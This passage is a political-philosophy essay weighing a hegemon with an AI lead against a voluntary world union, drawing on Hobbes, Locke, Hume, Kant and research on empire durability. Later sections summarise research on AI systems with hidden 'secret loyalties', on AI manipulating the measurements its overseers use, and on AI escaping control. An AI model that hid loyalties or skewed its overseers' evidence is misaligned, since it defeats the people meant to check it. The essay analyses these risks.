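A leading state that gave up some of its computing power would be less able to abuse other states, but this alone would not give the new authority a right to govern them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

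Any government benefits when people believe it has a right to rule, because they obey without being forced. According to *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a paper critical of Buchanan and Keohane's argument, the two think that global institutions need this belief to work efficiently. But a government can produce the belief through schools and newspapers, and one with very persuasive AI might do it more thoroughly. So a world order that everybody accepted might still have no right to rule.

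### Promises made in fear

Hobbes thought that a conqueror could gain as good a right to rule as anyone. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* of *Leviathan* (1651), he compares two ways of getting a sovereign, a ruler or assembly with final authority. People may choose one because they fear each other, or submit to a conqueror because they fear him. Both groups act out of fear, he argues, so if fear made promises void, no subject of any government would have a duty to obey.

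For Hobbes, a conqueror's right to rule comes from the defeated people's promise to obey in exchange for their lives and bodily freedom, not from winning the war. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so Hobbes thinks he may kill his captor and run. In an earlier chapter, Hobbes holds governments to promises made out of fear too, so a weaker prince who makes a bad peace has to keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises.

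On Hobbes's view, a country that surrendered to a state with overwhelming AI would owe it obedience, and a country that joined a union for fear of nuclear war would owe the union just as much. He has a point about fear, since few people would propose a world union if they weren't afraid of nuclear weapons. But he ignores who causes the fear. A drowning man who promises a reward to a lifeboat crew and a hostage who promises a ransom are both afraid of dying, but only the hostage is promising money to the people who put him in danger.

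Locke built his account of conquest on the difference between force and consent. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he imagines a robber who breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him sign away his estate. The robber gets no title to the estate, and a king who does the same thing with an army gets no title to a country. Locke compares a forced promise to a stolen horse, which the thief ought to return at once and the owner may take back.

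Under Locke's rules, even a conqueror with a just cause gains little. Suppose a rival bombed American data centres without provocation, and the United States won the war that followed. It could punish the people who took part in the attack and claim compensation, but it would gain no authority over the rest of the population or over anybody's children. It couldn't keep the rival's land as compensation either, because a war rarely destroys more than a year or two of produce, and Locke thought permanent possession of the land was worth far more.

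Locke thinks a conqueror's government can become legitimate only by giving the descendants of the conquered a constitution that they freely choose. Until then, they keep the right to throw the government off. Something like this choice happened in West Germany, where elected state parliaments approved the new constitution in 1949. The Western occupiers still had troops there and had to approve the text, so a strict follower of Locke might date the consent from later, when German voters were free to change the system but kept it.

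### Hume's doubts about consent

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that Locke's standard would condemn almost every government in history. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he calls popular consent the best foundation a government can have, but finds that nearly every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. When the English Parliament replaced its king in 1688–89, Hume notes, a majority of some seven hundred men decided the matter for nearly ten million people. Even the Achaean League, a union of Greek cities that he considered the freest democracy of the ancient world, forced some cities to join.

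The American union would probably not have impressed him much more. Perhaps 160,000 people voted for delegates to the conventions that ratified its constitution, in a country of nearly four million people, about 700,000 of them enslaved.

Hume also rejects the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compares a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The objection applies even more strongly to a world government, since people would have no other country to move to.

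Hume argues that people should obey their government because society can't survive without one. The duty to keep promises rests on the same need, so deriving obedience from a promise adds nothing. Over time, people come to see a conqueror's heirs as their proper rulers. A state that conquered the world could hope to gain a right to rule this way in a few generations, but it would have none when it attacked. Hume explains why people need some government, and nearly everyone already has one. If long rule gives a right to rule, existing states have that right before a newcomer does.

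Hume's argument has a weakness that AI makes worse. He holds that general opinion is ultimately the only standard for moral questions. That was more reasonable when rulers had only crude ways of changing what people thought. A hegemon whose AI shaped the news and schoolbooks of billions of people could manufacture the opinion that Hume would accept as giving it the right to rule.

### Kant's league and the universal monarchy

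Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law are in a condition of war, and he thought reason required them to leave it. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he says they may not force each other out of it. Individuals with no government may compel one another to live under laws, but states already have laws at home and have therefore "outgrown compulsion from others". Since states don't want a world republic, Kant recommends a voluntary league that would spread gradually. He expects a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs the rest, to end in despotism.

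Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant kept a world republic as the goal and objected only to creating it by force, though many readers have concluded that he gave it up as impractical. If states were forced to join, the strongest state would set the terms and might destroy free institutions that weaker states had built. Forcing a dictatorship to join would also wrong its people, who might want to be rid of their dictator without wanting to join. Kleingeld points to failed attempts by revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States to impose their systems abroad.

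She quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson for the opposite view, that the great powers could agree on a world state and compel other countries to join. If the United States and China did this, only those two countries would have consented to the new order, and the other 190 or so would have been conquered.

Kant also forbids one state to acquire another by purchase, because a state is a society of people, not property. This would matter if a leader outgrew everyone else and could pay other governments to submit, since a dictator who took the money would be selling something that didn't belong to him.

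Kant admits that his league would be in constant danger of breaking down. In 1795 a breakdown meant another war much like the last one, but today it could mean a nuclear war before states reach the agreement that Kant thought a world republic needed.

### The case for a good hegemon

The best argument for a hegemon is that it might end the danger of nuclear war sooner. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, and that a hegemon could disarm everyone in five years while a voluntary union would take fifty. The chance of a war before disarmament is then about 5 per cent with the hegemon and 39 per cent with the union. The hegemon is safer unless the attempt to become dominant has more than about a 36 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war.

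That threshold falls if the hegemon might become a tyranny. Suppose a lasting tyranny would be as bad as a nuclear war, and the attempt at dominance carries a 20 per cent chance of war. The hegemon is then better only if its chance of becoming tyrannical is below about 20 per cent. Nobody knows the numbers, and a reasonable person could believe figures that favour either side. The comparison also assumes that the union could not become tyrannical.

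A defender of the hegemon can also appeal to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already had reason to do, even if they didn't choose it. Every nuclear state has a reason to disarm if the others do, but none wants to go first. An authority that could make them all disarm together would help each act on that reason.

A hegemon might rule well. Hume writes that people across the Roman world were extremely grateful to Augustus, who had taken power by violence after years of civil war. But Kant argues that good rulers prove nothing about a form of government. His examples are Titus and Marcus Aurelius, who reigned as well as anyone but were succeeded by Domitian and Commodus, although everyone knew early enough that both heirs were unfit.

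If a hegemon promised to hold power only until a proper union was ready, its subjects would have to rely on its word, because nobody could punish a state stronger than all the others combined for staying on. The Romans also granted temporary power, appointing a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But other Romans could have punished a dictator who stayed on.

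### What the modern tests require

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, by Buchanan and Keohane, proposes that a legitimate global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and its conduct must roughly match its own rules and goals. Outsiders also need enough reliable information to judge it and some way to challenge it. This standard is stricter than the consent of states, which Buchanan and Keohane reject because many governments don't speak for their people. It is less demanding than the full democracy people now expect of states, which they reject because global institutions can't realistically achieve it.

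A hegemon that prevented nuclear war might provide more benefit than any feasible alternative. It would do worse on consent, because other democracies could withdraw theirs without changing what it did. It would also have no need to tell outsiders the truth. A union could meet this standard more easily, but it could also fail, for instance by promising equal inspections and never inspecting its strongest member.

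The republican objection would apply even to a hegemon that behaved perfectly. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has an unchecked power to interfere with them. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but he still has to keep the master in a good mood, and he knows that the kindness could end at any time. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends this argument to whole peoples, whom neither another state nor an international agency should dominate. The objection would therefore also apply to a union whose members could not control its central institutions.

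A defender of the hegemon can fairly reply that a citizen of Costa Rica, which has no army, already lives at the mercy of nine nuclear-armed governments and can't vote any of them out. If a hegemon disarmed the other eight, only one government would have that power over her. But the nine restrain each other, at least a little, so she would be better off under the hegemon only if the nine were likely to kill her by accident. The argument therefore depends again on the odds of nuclear war.

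### How free is the consent of states?

The case for union relies on consent, but a state may consent without the consent of its people. The V-Dem Institute estimates that roughly seven in ten people live under autocratic governments. If all those governments signed a treaty of union, most of the people it bound would have had no say in it.

Requiring countries to be democracies before they join would leave out China and Russia, without which the union could do little about nuclear weapons. It would also give a powerful democracy an excuse to overthrow their governments. Republican theorists disagree about whether dominating an unrepresentative state wrongs anyone. According to *The Domination of States*, Pettit thinks only states that represent their people have a valid claim against outside domination. The article itself argues that anyone who dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates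 its people, because outsiders then control the people's basic power to constitute their own state. If this is right, a leading democracy could not liberate a country by using its AI to rule it.

However, a dictator may have a claim to be left alone without having the right to sign away his people's powers. How much this matters depends on which powers the union takes. Deudney's union would take away a government's ability to launch nuclear weapons at short notice. Few people would lose a freedom they valued, so a dictator's signature might be good enough. A union that taxed people, drafted them or controlled what AI they could use would need much better evidence that they had agreed to it.

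A state can also consent under pressure without being threatened. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, which is consistent with Locke's view that promises extorted by force are not binding. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure as well, but the conference only adopted a declaration condemning such pressure. Suppose a country signs a treaty because it expects a rival to be unbeatable within a year. If nobody has threatened it, the treaty is legally valid, even though the country might have accepted the same terms in a surrender.

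Union by consent can put small states in a similar position. Rhode Island sent no delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and refused for nearly three years to join the union. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it, and later that month Rhode Island's convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32. No one had invaded, but staying out would have badly hurt its economy. A small country that stayed outside a union controlling the world's advanced chips might be in a worse position, since it could not easily make its own.

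The union's terms may not look neutral. Inoguchi complains that Deudney builds his theory from the Western tradition, although republican ideas also appear in many non-Western countries' political histories. Craig expects Moscow and Beijing to see the union as American rule, and a constitution drawn only from Montesquieu and Madison would give them another reason to do so.

### A fair offer from a state that could crush everyone

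Suppose one country has an AI lead large enough to defeat all the others. It invites every country into a union with equal votes, shared benefits from AI, inspections that cover its own data centres, and a right to leave. It has never threatened anyone and promises to leave alone any country that declines, but everyone knows it could defeat them.

Hobbes would say the countries that signed must keep their word. They knew how strong the leader was when they signed, so they couldn't later use its strength as an excuse, though a frightening new weapon might release them. It is less clear that the leader must keep its own promises. If it is the sovereign, Hobbes thinks it can do its subjects no injustice. If it is only one member, nobody can force it to keep its promises, and Hobbes thinks such promises lapse once either side has reasonable grounds for suspicion. Either way, the fair terms depend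 only on the leader's goodwill.

Locke would see no robbery here, because the leader hasn't used force. The countries that joined would owe the union obedience, and the rest would owe it nothing. He might still ask how the leader became so strong. Elsewhere in the *Second Treatise* he writes that anyone who tries to get another man into his absolute power puts himself into a state of war with him. By that standard, a country that had raced to build AI in order to dominate the others would have put itself into a state of war with them before it made its generous offer.

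Hume would approve of these terms, since few of the founders he discusses offered any nearly as good. But he also denies that people consent to a usurper merely by living quietly under his garrisons, so a complete set of signatures would not convince him that everyone had agreed.

Kant would allow the union because no state was forced to join, but he would then examine its constitution. He calls a government despotic if it both makes the laws and carries them out. He also holds that nobody may lawfully bind others without submitting to the same law. Equal votes and shared inspections formally satisfy this second principle. But if the union's court ruled against the leader and the leader ignored the ruling, that would show the members that the union was a universal monarchy.

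Buchanan and Keohane would probably accept the union if democracies joined it and kept supporting it. Their test compares an institution with feasible alternatives, and a world in which nobody has a huge lead is no longer feasible.

Pettit would object whatever terms the leader offered, because members and refusers alike would depend on its continued good behaviour, and a refuser would be independent only by its permission. This diagnosis seems right, but withdrawing the offer would leave everyone just as exposed. To solve the problem, the leader would have to give up its ability to crush the others.

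If the leader handed over chips before asking for signatures, countries could refuse with less fear. If it couldn't do that, it could promise a second vote once the members were able to defeat it together. Locke held that conquered peoples owe nothing until they can choose freely, and a second vote would extend that protection to peoples who had signed under pressure. But states might put off the vote forever. United Nations members had to consider a conference to review the Charter after ten years, and they have never held one.

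### Rulers with advisers nobody can understand

An order that passed these tests at first could fail them later if people lost the ability to judge their rulers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost sets out six tests, tries each on an existing institution, and then applies them all to an imaginary AI far more capable than any person. The AI has authority over one limited field, elected governments can suspend it, and it sincerely tries to do its job.

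| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people follow the reasons for decisions? | A secret risk score in American criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can someone demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
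| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels can't? | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

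The sentencing example shows how the first failure differs from ordinary secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits and did not let it decide the sentence. The company refused to disclose how the program worked, calling it a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help if an AI's reasoning was too complicated for any person to follow.

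Rost also argues that checks that are normally independent would fail together. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its head and appoint a new one. If three independent checks each miss one abuse in five, together they miss only one in 125. But if all three depend on overseers understanding what the AI is doing, and overseers fail to understand it in one case out of five, all three miss the same abuses and a fifth get through.

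One might object that these tests come from democratic and republican theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which a rigged test would not produce. That answers the charge of rigging, but it won't persuade someone who judges a ruler only by outcomes. That person still has to measure the outcomes, and an AI that understands the measurements better than its overseers can influence what they show. The overseers lack the understanding they would need to check for this.

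Human rulers with AI advisers are a milder case, because people can vote the rulers out. But Rost expects the two problems that need new theory to arise here too, well before any AI governs. Suppose a hegemon's president orders an ally to close a laboratory because an AI has concluded that the lab's research would lead to a terrible weapon within three years. The ally obeys and no weapon appears. Neither the ally nor the president's voters can tell whether the AI was right. They can't apply even Raz's modest test, because it requires a track record they can compare with what would otherwise have happened.

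In a union whose members had AI systems of similar ability, the ally could have its own AI examine the same evidence and then dispute the order before a common court. Rost suggests a comparable arrangement, in which several AI systems check one another. These checks would work less well if the same company built every member's system, since all of them might make the same mistake.

Members would also be tempted to give such a court, or its AI, more work each time it did well. Rost warns that a series of proper votes could strip national governments of their powers this way. The European Union lets national parliaments object when a draft law goes beyond what the Union needs to do. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a draft on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it withdrew the draft because too few governments supported it. The rules would have let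 it proceed despite the parliaments' objections.

Rost also suggests confining AI to fields where people can judge the outcome for themselves. Deudney's limited union would mostly meet this condition. Its inspectors might use AI to decide where to look for hidden uranium, but they could assess what they found themselves. A union governing AI would meet the condition less fully, because its inspectors could count chips unaided but might need another AI to judge whether a new model was dangerous.

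## Which order would last longer

Passing Rost's tests would not guarantee that an order lasts, and an order that failed them all might still last for centuries. Durability means how long an order lasts and how well it survives shocks, succession and shifts of power. Scholars have measured the durability of empires far more often than that of unions. Nobody can measure it for a global order, because none has existed.

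### How long empires have lasted

The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured states on historical maps and counted how long each one held more than half of its largest stable area. Among 78 large states that had run their course, the median duration was 130 years, and only sixteen reached 300. Better communications made empires bigger, but he found no trend in how long they lasted over five thousand years.

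States that grew slowly lasted a little longer. Taagepera's rough formula is D = 25√R, where D is how many years a state lasted and R is how many years it took to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its full size. By this formula, a state that took a century to grow would last about 250 years, and one that took four years would last about fifty. The correlation is weak, though, and he distrusts most measured rise times of twenty years or less, the ones that would matter for a sudden conquest with AI.

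Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, used Taagepera's data on 41 empires from before AD 600. Their lifespans averaged about 220 years and fitted a curve on which the risk of collapse doesn't depend on age, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. On that curve, an empire of any age has about one chance in 220 of ending in a given year, a 63 per cent chance of surviving another century and about a 1 per cent chance of surviving another thousand years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same kind of curve for 168 empires, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210.

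In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found instead that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. Their sample was larger, with 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. On either account, surviving for a few centuries doesn't make a state safer.

There is also little warning before a large empire collapses. Ciliberti counted how many modern countries each empire covered over its life. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half, stayed at that size and then collapsed. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before collapsing.

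All these figures depend on what counts as an ending. Taagepera counts territories rather than governments, so he treats Russia as one state from Muscovy through the Soviet Union to the present. The Soviet collapse doesn't end it, because Moscow kept about three quarters of the land. Ciliberti counts every Chinese dynasty separately but treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire. In the list that Discover reprints, Qin China lasts 2.9 centuries, although the Qin dynasty ruled a united China for only fifteen years. The entry must include the Han dynasty that followed, so a dynasty that collapsed quickly is listed as a long-lasting empire.

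No comparable figures exist for unions. Ciliberti defines an empire as one state ruling over others, which deliberately excludes federations. Outsiders ended several lasting unions. Rome dissolved the Achaean League in 146 BC, and French armies overthrew the Dutch Republic in 1795 and the old Swiss Confederation in 1798. Neither a world union nor a world empire could end that way. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually need a rare external shock to bring them down, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. An order with no outsiders would be exposed only to shocks like the climate crisis.

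A world order could therefore last longer than anything in these samples. But it could also lose the pressure from rivals that had kept its members or officials together. Even the British Empire, the largest ever, covered only 26 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica at its peak in the 1920s, so any conclusion about the whole planet goes far beyond the data.

### Three fast collapses

The king of Qin defeated the last of his rivals in 221 BC and called himself the First Emperor. He abolished the old kingdoms, sent his own officials to govern their lands, and imposed one script and one set of weights. He died on a journey in 210 BC. His chancellor and a senior eunuch hid the death, forged an order telling his eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne.

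Conscripts rebelled the following year. According to the historian Sima Qian, rain had made them late for duty, and since the penalty for lateness was death, they had nothing to lose by rebelling. This account may be later propaganda, because the Qin legal texts that archaeologists found in 1975 mention only fines for lateness. The revolt spread quickly through the conquered kingdoms, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC.

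The Han dynasty reunited China four years later. It kept much of the Qin administration but eased the burdens on farmers, and at first it let relatives and allies of the emperor rule kingdoms in the east. With one interruption, it lasted about four centuries. The First Emperor united China by force, but another dynasty built the order that lasted, and the same could happen to anyone who unites the world by force.

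The United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, lasted from February 1958 to September 1961. Egypt had several times as many people as Syria, and Nasser governed Syria much as he governed Egypt. He banned Syria's political parties, gave Egyptians important posts there, and in July 1961 nationalised banks and large companies. Syrian officers seized Damascus on 28 September. Nasser sent paratroopers, then called off the operation.

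The West Indies Federation, which joined ten British colonies in the Caribbean, lasted from January 1958 to May 1962. Jamaica had just over half the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the elected house. The federal government could not levy an income tax for its first five years and relied mainly on contributions from the members. Many Jamaicans expected to pay for the smaller islands. A conference agreed in June 1961 to give Jamaica nearly half the seats, but three months later 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Eric Williams, the premier of Trinidad and Tobago, said the federation could not survive without Jamaica, and his colony, the next largest member, left too.

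The Arab union is poor evidence against negarchy, since it was a hierarchy from the start. The Caribbean case is a bigger problem for Deudney, because the members did share power, and the federation still broke up as soon as its largest member saw no advantage in staying.

The two unions also ended almost without bloodshed, while the Qin collapse led to years of civil war. An order that breaks up easily does less harm when it fails. But a world union that broke up would return its members to the nuclear anarchy they had joined it to escape.

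### A union that fought to stay together

In 1790 the northern and southern American states had about equal populations. By 1860 the free states had about 60 per cent of the people, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year without any electoral votes from slave states. Slaveholders concluded that a northern majority would outvote them from then on. They were like the declining state in Fearon's argument, which has little reason to trust promises.

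In March 1861 Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever interfering with slavery in the states, and Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection. Seven states had already left, and the offer didn't bring them back. A growing majority could stop honouring the amendment once it was strong enough.

The US Constitution did not say whether a state could leave. Eleven states claimed they could, the federal government denied it, and the war that followed killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers. Afterwards federal troops occupied the South, and most of the defeated states regained their seats in Congress only after ratifying an amendment they disliked. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that no state could secede on its own authority.

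The United States, which Deudney takes as his model, held together by consent for 72 years and then needed force to survive the Civil War. Counted from 1789, it is now 237 years old and has lasted longer than 27 of Arbesman's 41 empires. The Confederate states went to war to protect slavery, and the Union's armies freed nearly four million enslaved people, who had never consented to either side's constitution.

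A world union would face the same choice if a member tried to leave. Deudney's version allows withdrawal, so it would probably break up more easily than the American union, and with less violence. A union that forbade withdrawal might last longer, but it would have to be ready to fight the kind of war it was supposed to prevent, against a member that could build nuclear weapons.

### Why conquered peoples and loyal members give up

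Alexander Wendt, a political scientist known for arguing that shared ideas shape what states want, thinks a world empire would be unstable. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), he argues that individuals and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight for that recognition. As weapons become more destructive, denying recognition to those who demand it becomes more dangerous for powerful states. Wendt expects this pressure to push states through several stages of cooperation until they share a monopoly on legitimate force. This is a forecast, whereas Deudney's account concerns what is needed. A conqueror might unite the world sooner, but the conquered would still lack recognition, so the struggle would continue.

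Many empires have denied their subjects equality and still lasted for centuries. By Taagepera's count, Parthian and Sassanid rule in Iran lasted 700 years and Ottoman rule 390. Wendt can answer that such empires eventually fell, but that would be little comfort to people living under a world empire that took seven centuries to fall. His argument better explains why some empires lasted. Rome gave citizenship to nearly all its free inhabitants in AD 212, by which time many provincial families had served in its army and senate.

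The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the University of Oxford and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, reached a similar conclusion in an article on "AI empires" in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. They write that the most durable empires relied on informal cooperation with local elites, while those that depended heavily on coercion tended to be short-lived. They also argue that empires seldom fall to invaders, and more often fall because holding a large territory uses up the centre's money, its subjects' consent or the loyalty of its elites.

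Britain gave up territory after 1945 for financial reasons. It had war debts of more than twice its annual output and voters who wanted a welfare state. The battleship HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, is a technological example. It made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own much larger fleet, and this gave Germany a chance to catch up. A state that leads in AI could undo its own lead in the same way if its next breakthrough made its stock of chips and models worth little.

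Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think a great power can have two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at home. The United States spent about 881 billion dollars on interest in 2024, slightly more than on defence. The economist Andrew Watt objects that debts in a country's own currency need prudent management but are not a crushing burden on the government that issues it. He suggests that a hegemon needs real resources, and that the debate should keep those separate from finance.

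Watt's objection is a good one, and fast growth would weaken the financial argument further. If AI made an economy grow by 30 per cent a year, a debt equal to a year's output would shrink to half a year's output in under three years, leaving interest aside. The AI boom that could give a state dominance would therefore also make dominance easier to afford. Overextension is a greater danger to a leader with ordinary growth and unusually large commitments.

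Unions fail for a different reason, which is that a member can grow strong enough to do better by leaving. Suppose two equally strong countries produce 100 a year in a union. Apart, they would produce 80 in total and divide it according to their strength. The treaty gives each of them 50, more than the 40 each would get alone. If one later became strong enough to take 70 per cent of the 80, it would get 56 outside the union, and it would leave unless leaving cost it more than 6. A revised treaty that gave it 60 would keep it in, and the weaker country would get 40 instead of 24.

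Revising the terms works only if it happens early and the weaker member expects the stronger one not to demand more. The American constitution redistributes seats in the House of Representatives after each census, every ten years, so part of the bargain adjusts automatically. Jamaica got its extra seats only after its politicians had promised a referendum. If AI changed the balance of power between members within months, a union that renegotiated every ten years would adjust much too slowly.

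### Ruling without the cooperation of the ruled

Every ruler so far has needed many people to carry out orders, and those people have sometimes refused. The Massachusetts militia would not fight Shays's rebels, and in August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines that could police, fight and keep records might never refuse orders.

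Machines could also make up for a shortage of soldiers. A common rule of thumb from the RAND analyst James Quinlivan is that a contested occupation needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, the United States would need around 160 million of them to occupy the rest of the world, which is nearly half its population. If a machine could replace each one for $20,000, the force would cost about $3.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of one year's American output. No such machine exists yet, but its price would matter more to a world empire than most of the causes of overextension that historians have described.

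Conquerors have usually had too few people of their own and relied on local elites, who could ask for something in return. A conqueror with enough machines wouldn't need those elites, so the finding that cooperative empires last longest might stop being true. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Ferguson discusses a comparison by the historian Matthew Lowenstein between people and horses. American farms had about 20 million horses in the 1910s and 1.6 million in 1974, after tractors had replaced them. Lowenstein concludes that a weaker party can be treated very well while it is useful to a dominant one, but is ruined soon after it stops being useful.

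Lowenstein was writing about superintelligent machines and humanity, but the reasoning also applies to a government that gets its income and soldiers from machines. But unlike horses, people can see this coming and can vote, strike or rebel while rulers still need them.

Machines could also remove the problem of succession. John Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, and that half ended within ten years. That implies about seven successions a century, each of which risked something like the forged order that ruined the Qin.

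Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman carry this further in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AGI could let an institution keep the same goals for millions of years, in these steps:

1. Computers can copy information without error for as long as someone maintains them, so an exact record of the institution's goals need not drift.
2. AGI systems could interpret that record and act on it competently, and fresh copies of the original systems could check whether later ones had strayed.
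3. The systems would not grow old, so nobody would have to succeed them.
4. If the institution had no military or economic rival, no outsider could overthrow it.

An institution would need an annual risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million to have a better than even chance of lasting a million years. The empires in Arbesman's and Ciliberti's samples ran a risk around 5,000 times higher. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the causes of collapse one by one, not that the risk has already been falling. Their argument could fail if they missed a cause, such as a flaw that every copy of the AGI shares. If the institution did last, it would also preserve any mistake in its original goals.

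They argue that most of the world's major powers could agree to found such an institution and give it the means to defend itself, so lock-in could follow from consent as well as from conquest. Lock-in would make a union more durable too.

AI might also help unions in less drastic ways, by making promises to a weakening member harder to break. The slave states had no such guarantee when they seceded in 1861. Members of an AI-era union could jointly build a system that no single government could alter and have it enforce a narrow set of rules, for instance by shutting down undeclared data centres. Members would then have less reason to leave when they lost power relative to the others.

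Such a system would be only as trustworthy as the people who built it. A member with weak AI might be unable to tell whether a stronger partner had hidden something in the system. The members would also give up the ability to change their minds, unless the rules expired after a fixed time or a large majority could suspend them. An expiry date would bring back some of the uncertainty the system was meant to remove.

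### Empire abroad and liberty at home

Everyone under a hegemon depends on how the leading state governs itself. Republican writers have long warned that a republic that conquers others loses its own freedom, and Rome is their usual example. Its early soldiers were farmers who served for a season and went home. Once the wars moved overseas, soldiers served for years and looked to their generals for land when they retired. Montesquieu wrote in 1734 that they came to feel they belonged to their general rather than the republic. Sulla marched his army on Rome in 88 BC, Caesar did the same in 49 BC, and by 27 BC Augustus had made himself sole ruler.

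Conquest ended the Roman republic, but Rome ruled the Mediterranean for centuries afterward. A leading state's order could therefore outlast the constitution that people trusted when they accepted that order.

Britain is a counterexample, since it extended the vote at home while it governed about a quarter of the world. One explanation is that Parliament controlled the money, and much of Britain's power lay in its navy, which couldn't occupy London, and in an Indian army thousands of miles away. The warning seems to apply mainly when the force that wins abroad can also be used against the capital.

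Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it, which might be one company, a project leader or part of the security services, a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. They argue that a coup would become far more likely and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. They draw on a 2024 essay by Deudney and Devanshu Singh about whether republican limits could work on such a system. If no limits could, Katzke and Futerman think the best outcome left would be "enlightened despotism". They add that racing makes this worse, because a government in a hurry builds in secret and without public debate.

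Their argument is strongest if one project is far ahead of everyone both at home and abroad. With several American companies close together at the frontier, each could help the government resist a coup by another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also doubts that a state that won an AI race could remain stable internally. People who expect one country to dominate the world often overlook this question.

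The most detailed treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the fact that someone seizing power has always needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse. They identify three things that could remove this safeguard:

- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person.
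- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the public but follow hidden instructions, and these could spread through the government and the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI powerful enough to plan a coup, run cyber-attacks or design weapons.

They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. But a ruler could remove the trained refusal, so it matters who has the right to change the system.

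In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over limits on the military's use of the company's AI, Claude. As Tsiphorah Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government had never before applied to an American firm. Voters might reasonably dislike both possible outcomes, since a win for Anthropic would have let a private firm set limits on the army, while a win for the government would have removed one possible check on a president who wanted to misuse the army.

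A union could spread this risk. Suppose that over some period each of five countries has a 10 per cent chance of falling to a coup. If one of them dominates the world, there is a 10 per cent chance that plotters end up dominating it. If any three of the five must agree before the most powerful joint systems will run, the chance that plotters take over enough governments is about 0.9 per cent. The chance that at least one member falls is 41 per cent, so the union would often include a dictatorship and would need rules that still worked when it did.

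The calculation assumes that the coups are independent. If one company supplied all five governments and somebody had planted a secret loyalty in its systems, the risk to the union might be close to the risk to a single state. Using different suppliers would protect the union better than a clever voting rule.

### When nobody controls the AI

A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or officials depends on AI systems instead. The rapid progress that could give a state a decisive lead would also make those systems harder to control. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies would do the most damage if it escaped.

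A hegemon that governed through one family of AI systems could lose everything through a single failure. At a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of such a failure within a century would be 39 per cent. A union could use its members' different systems to check one another, as Rost suggests. It could also move more slowly, as long as its members didn't race each other.

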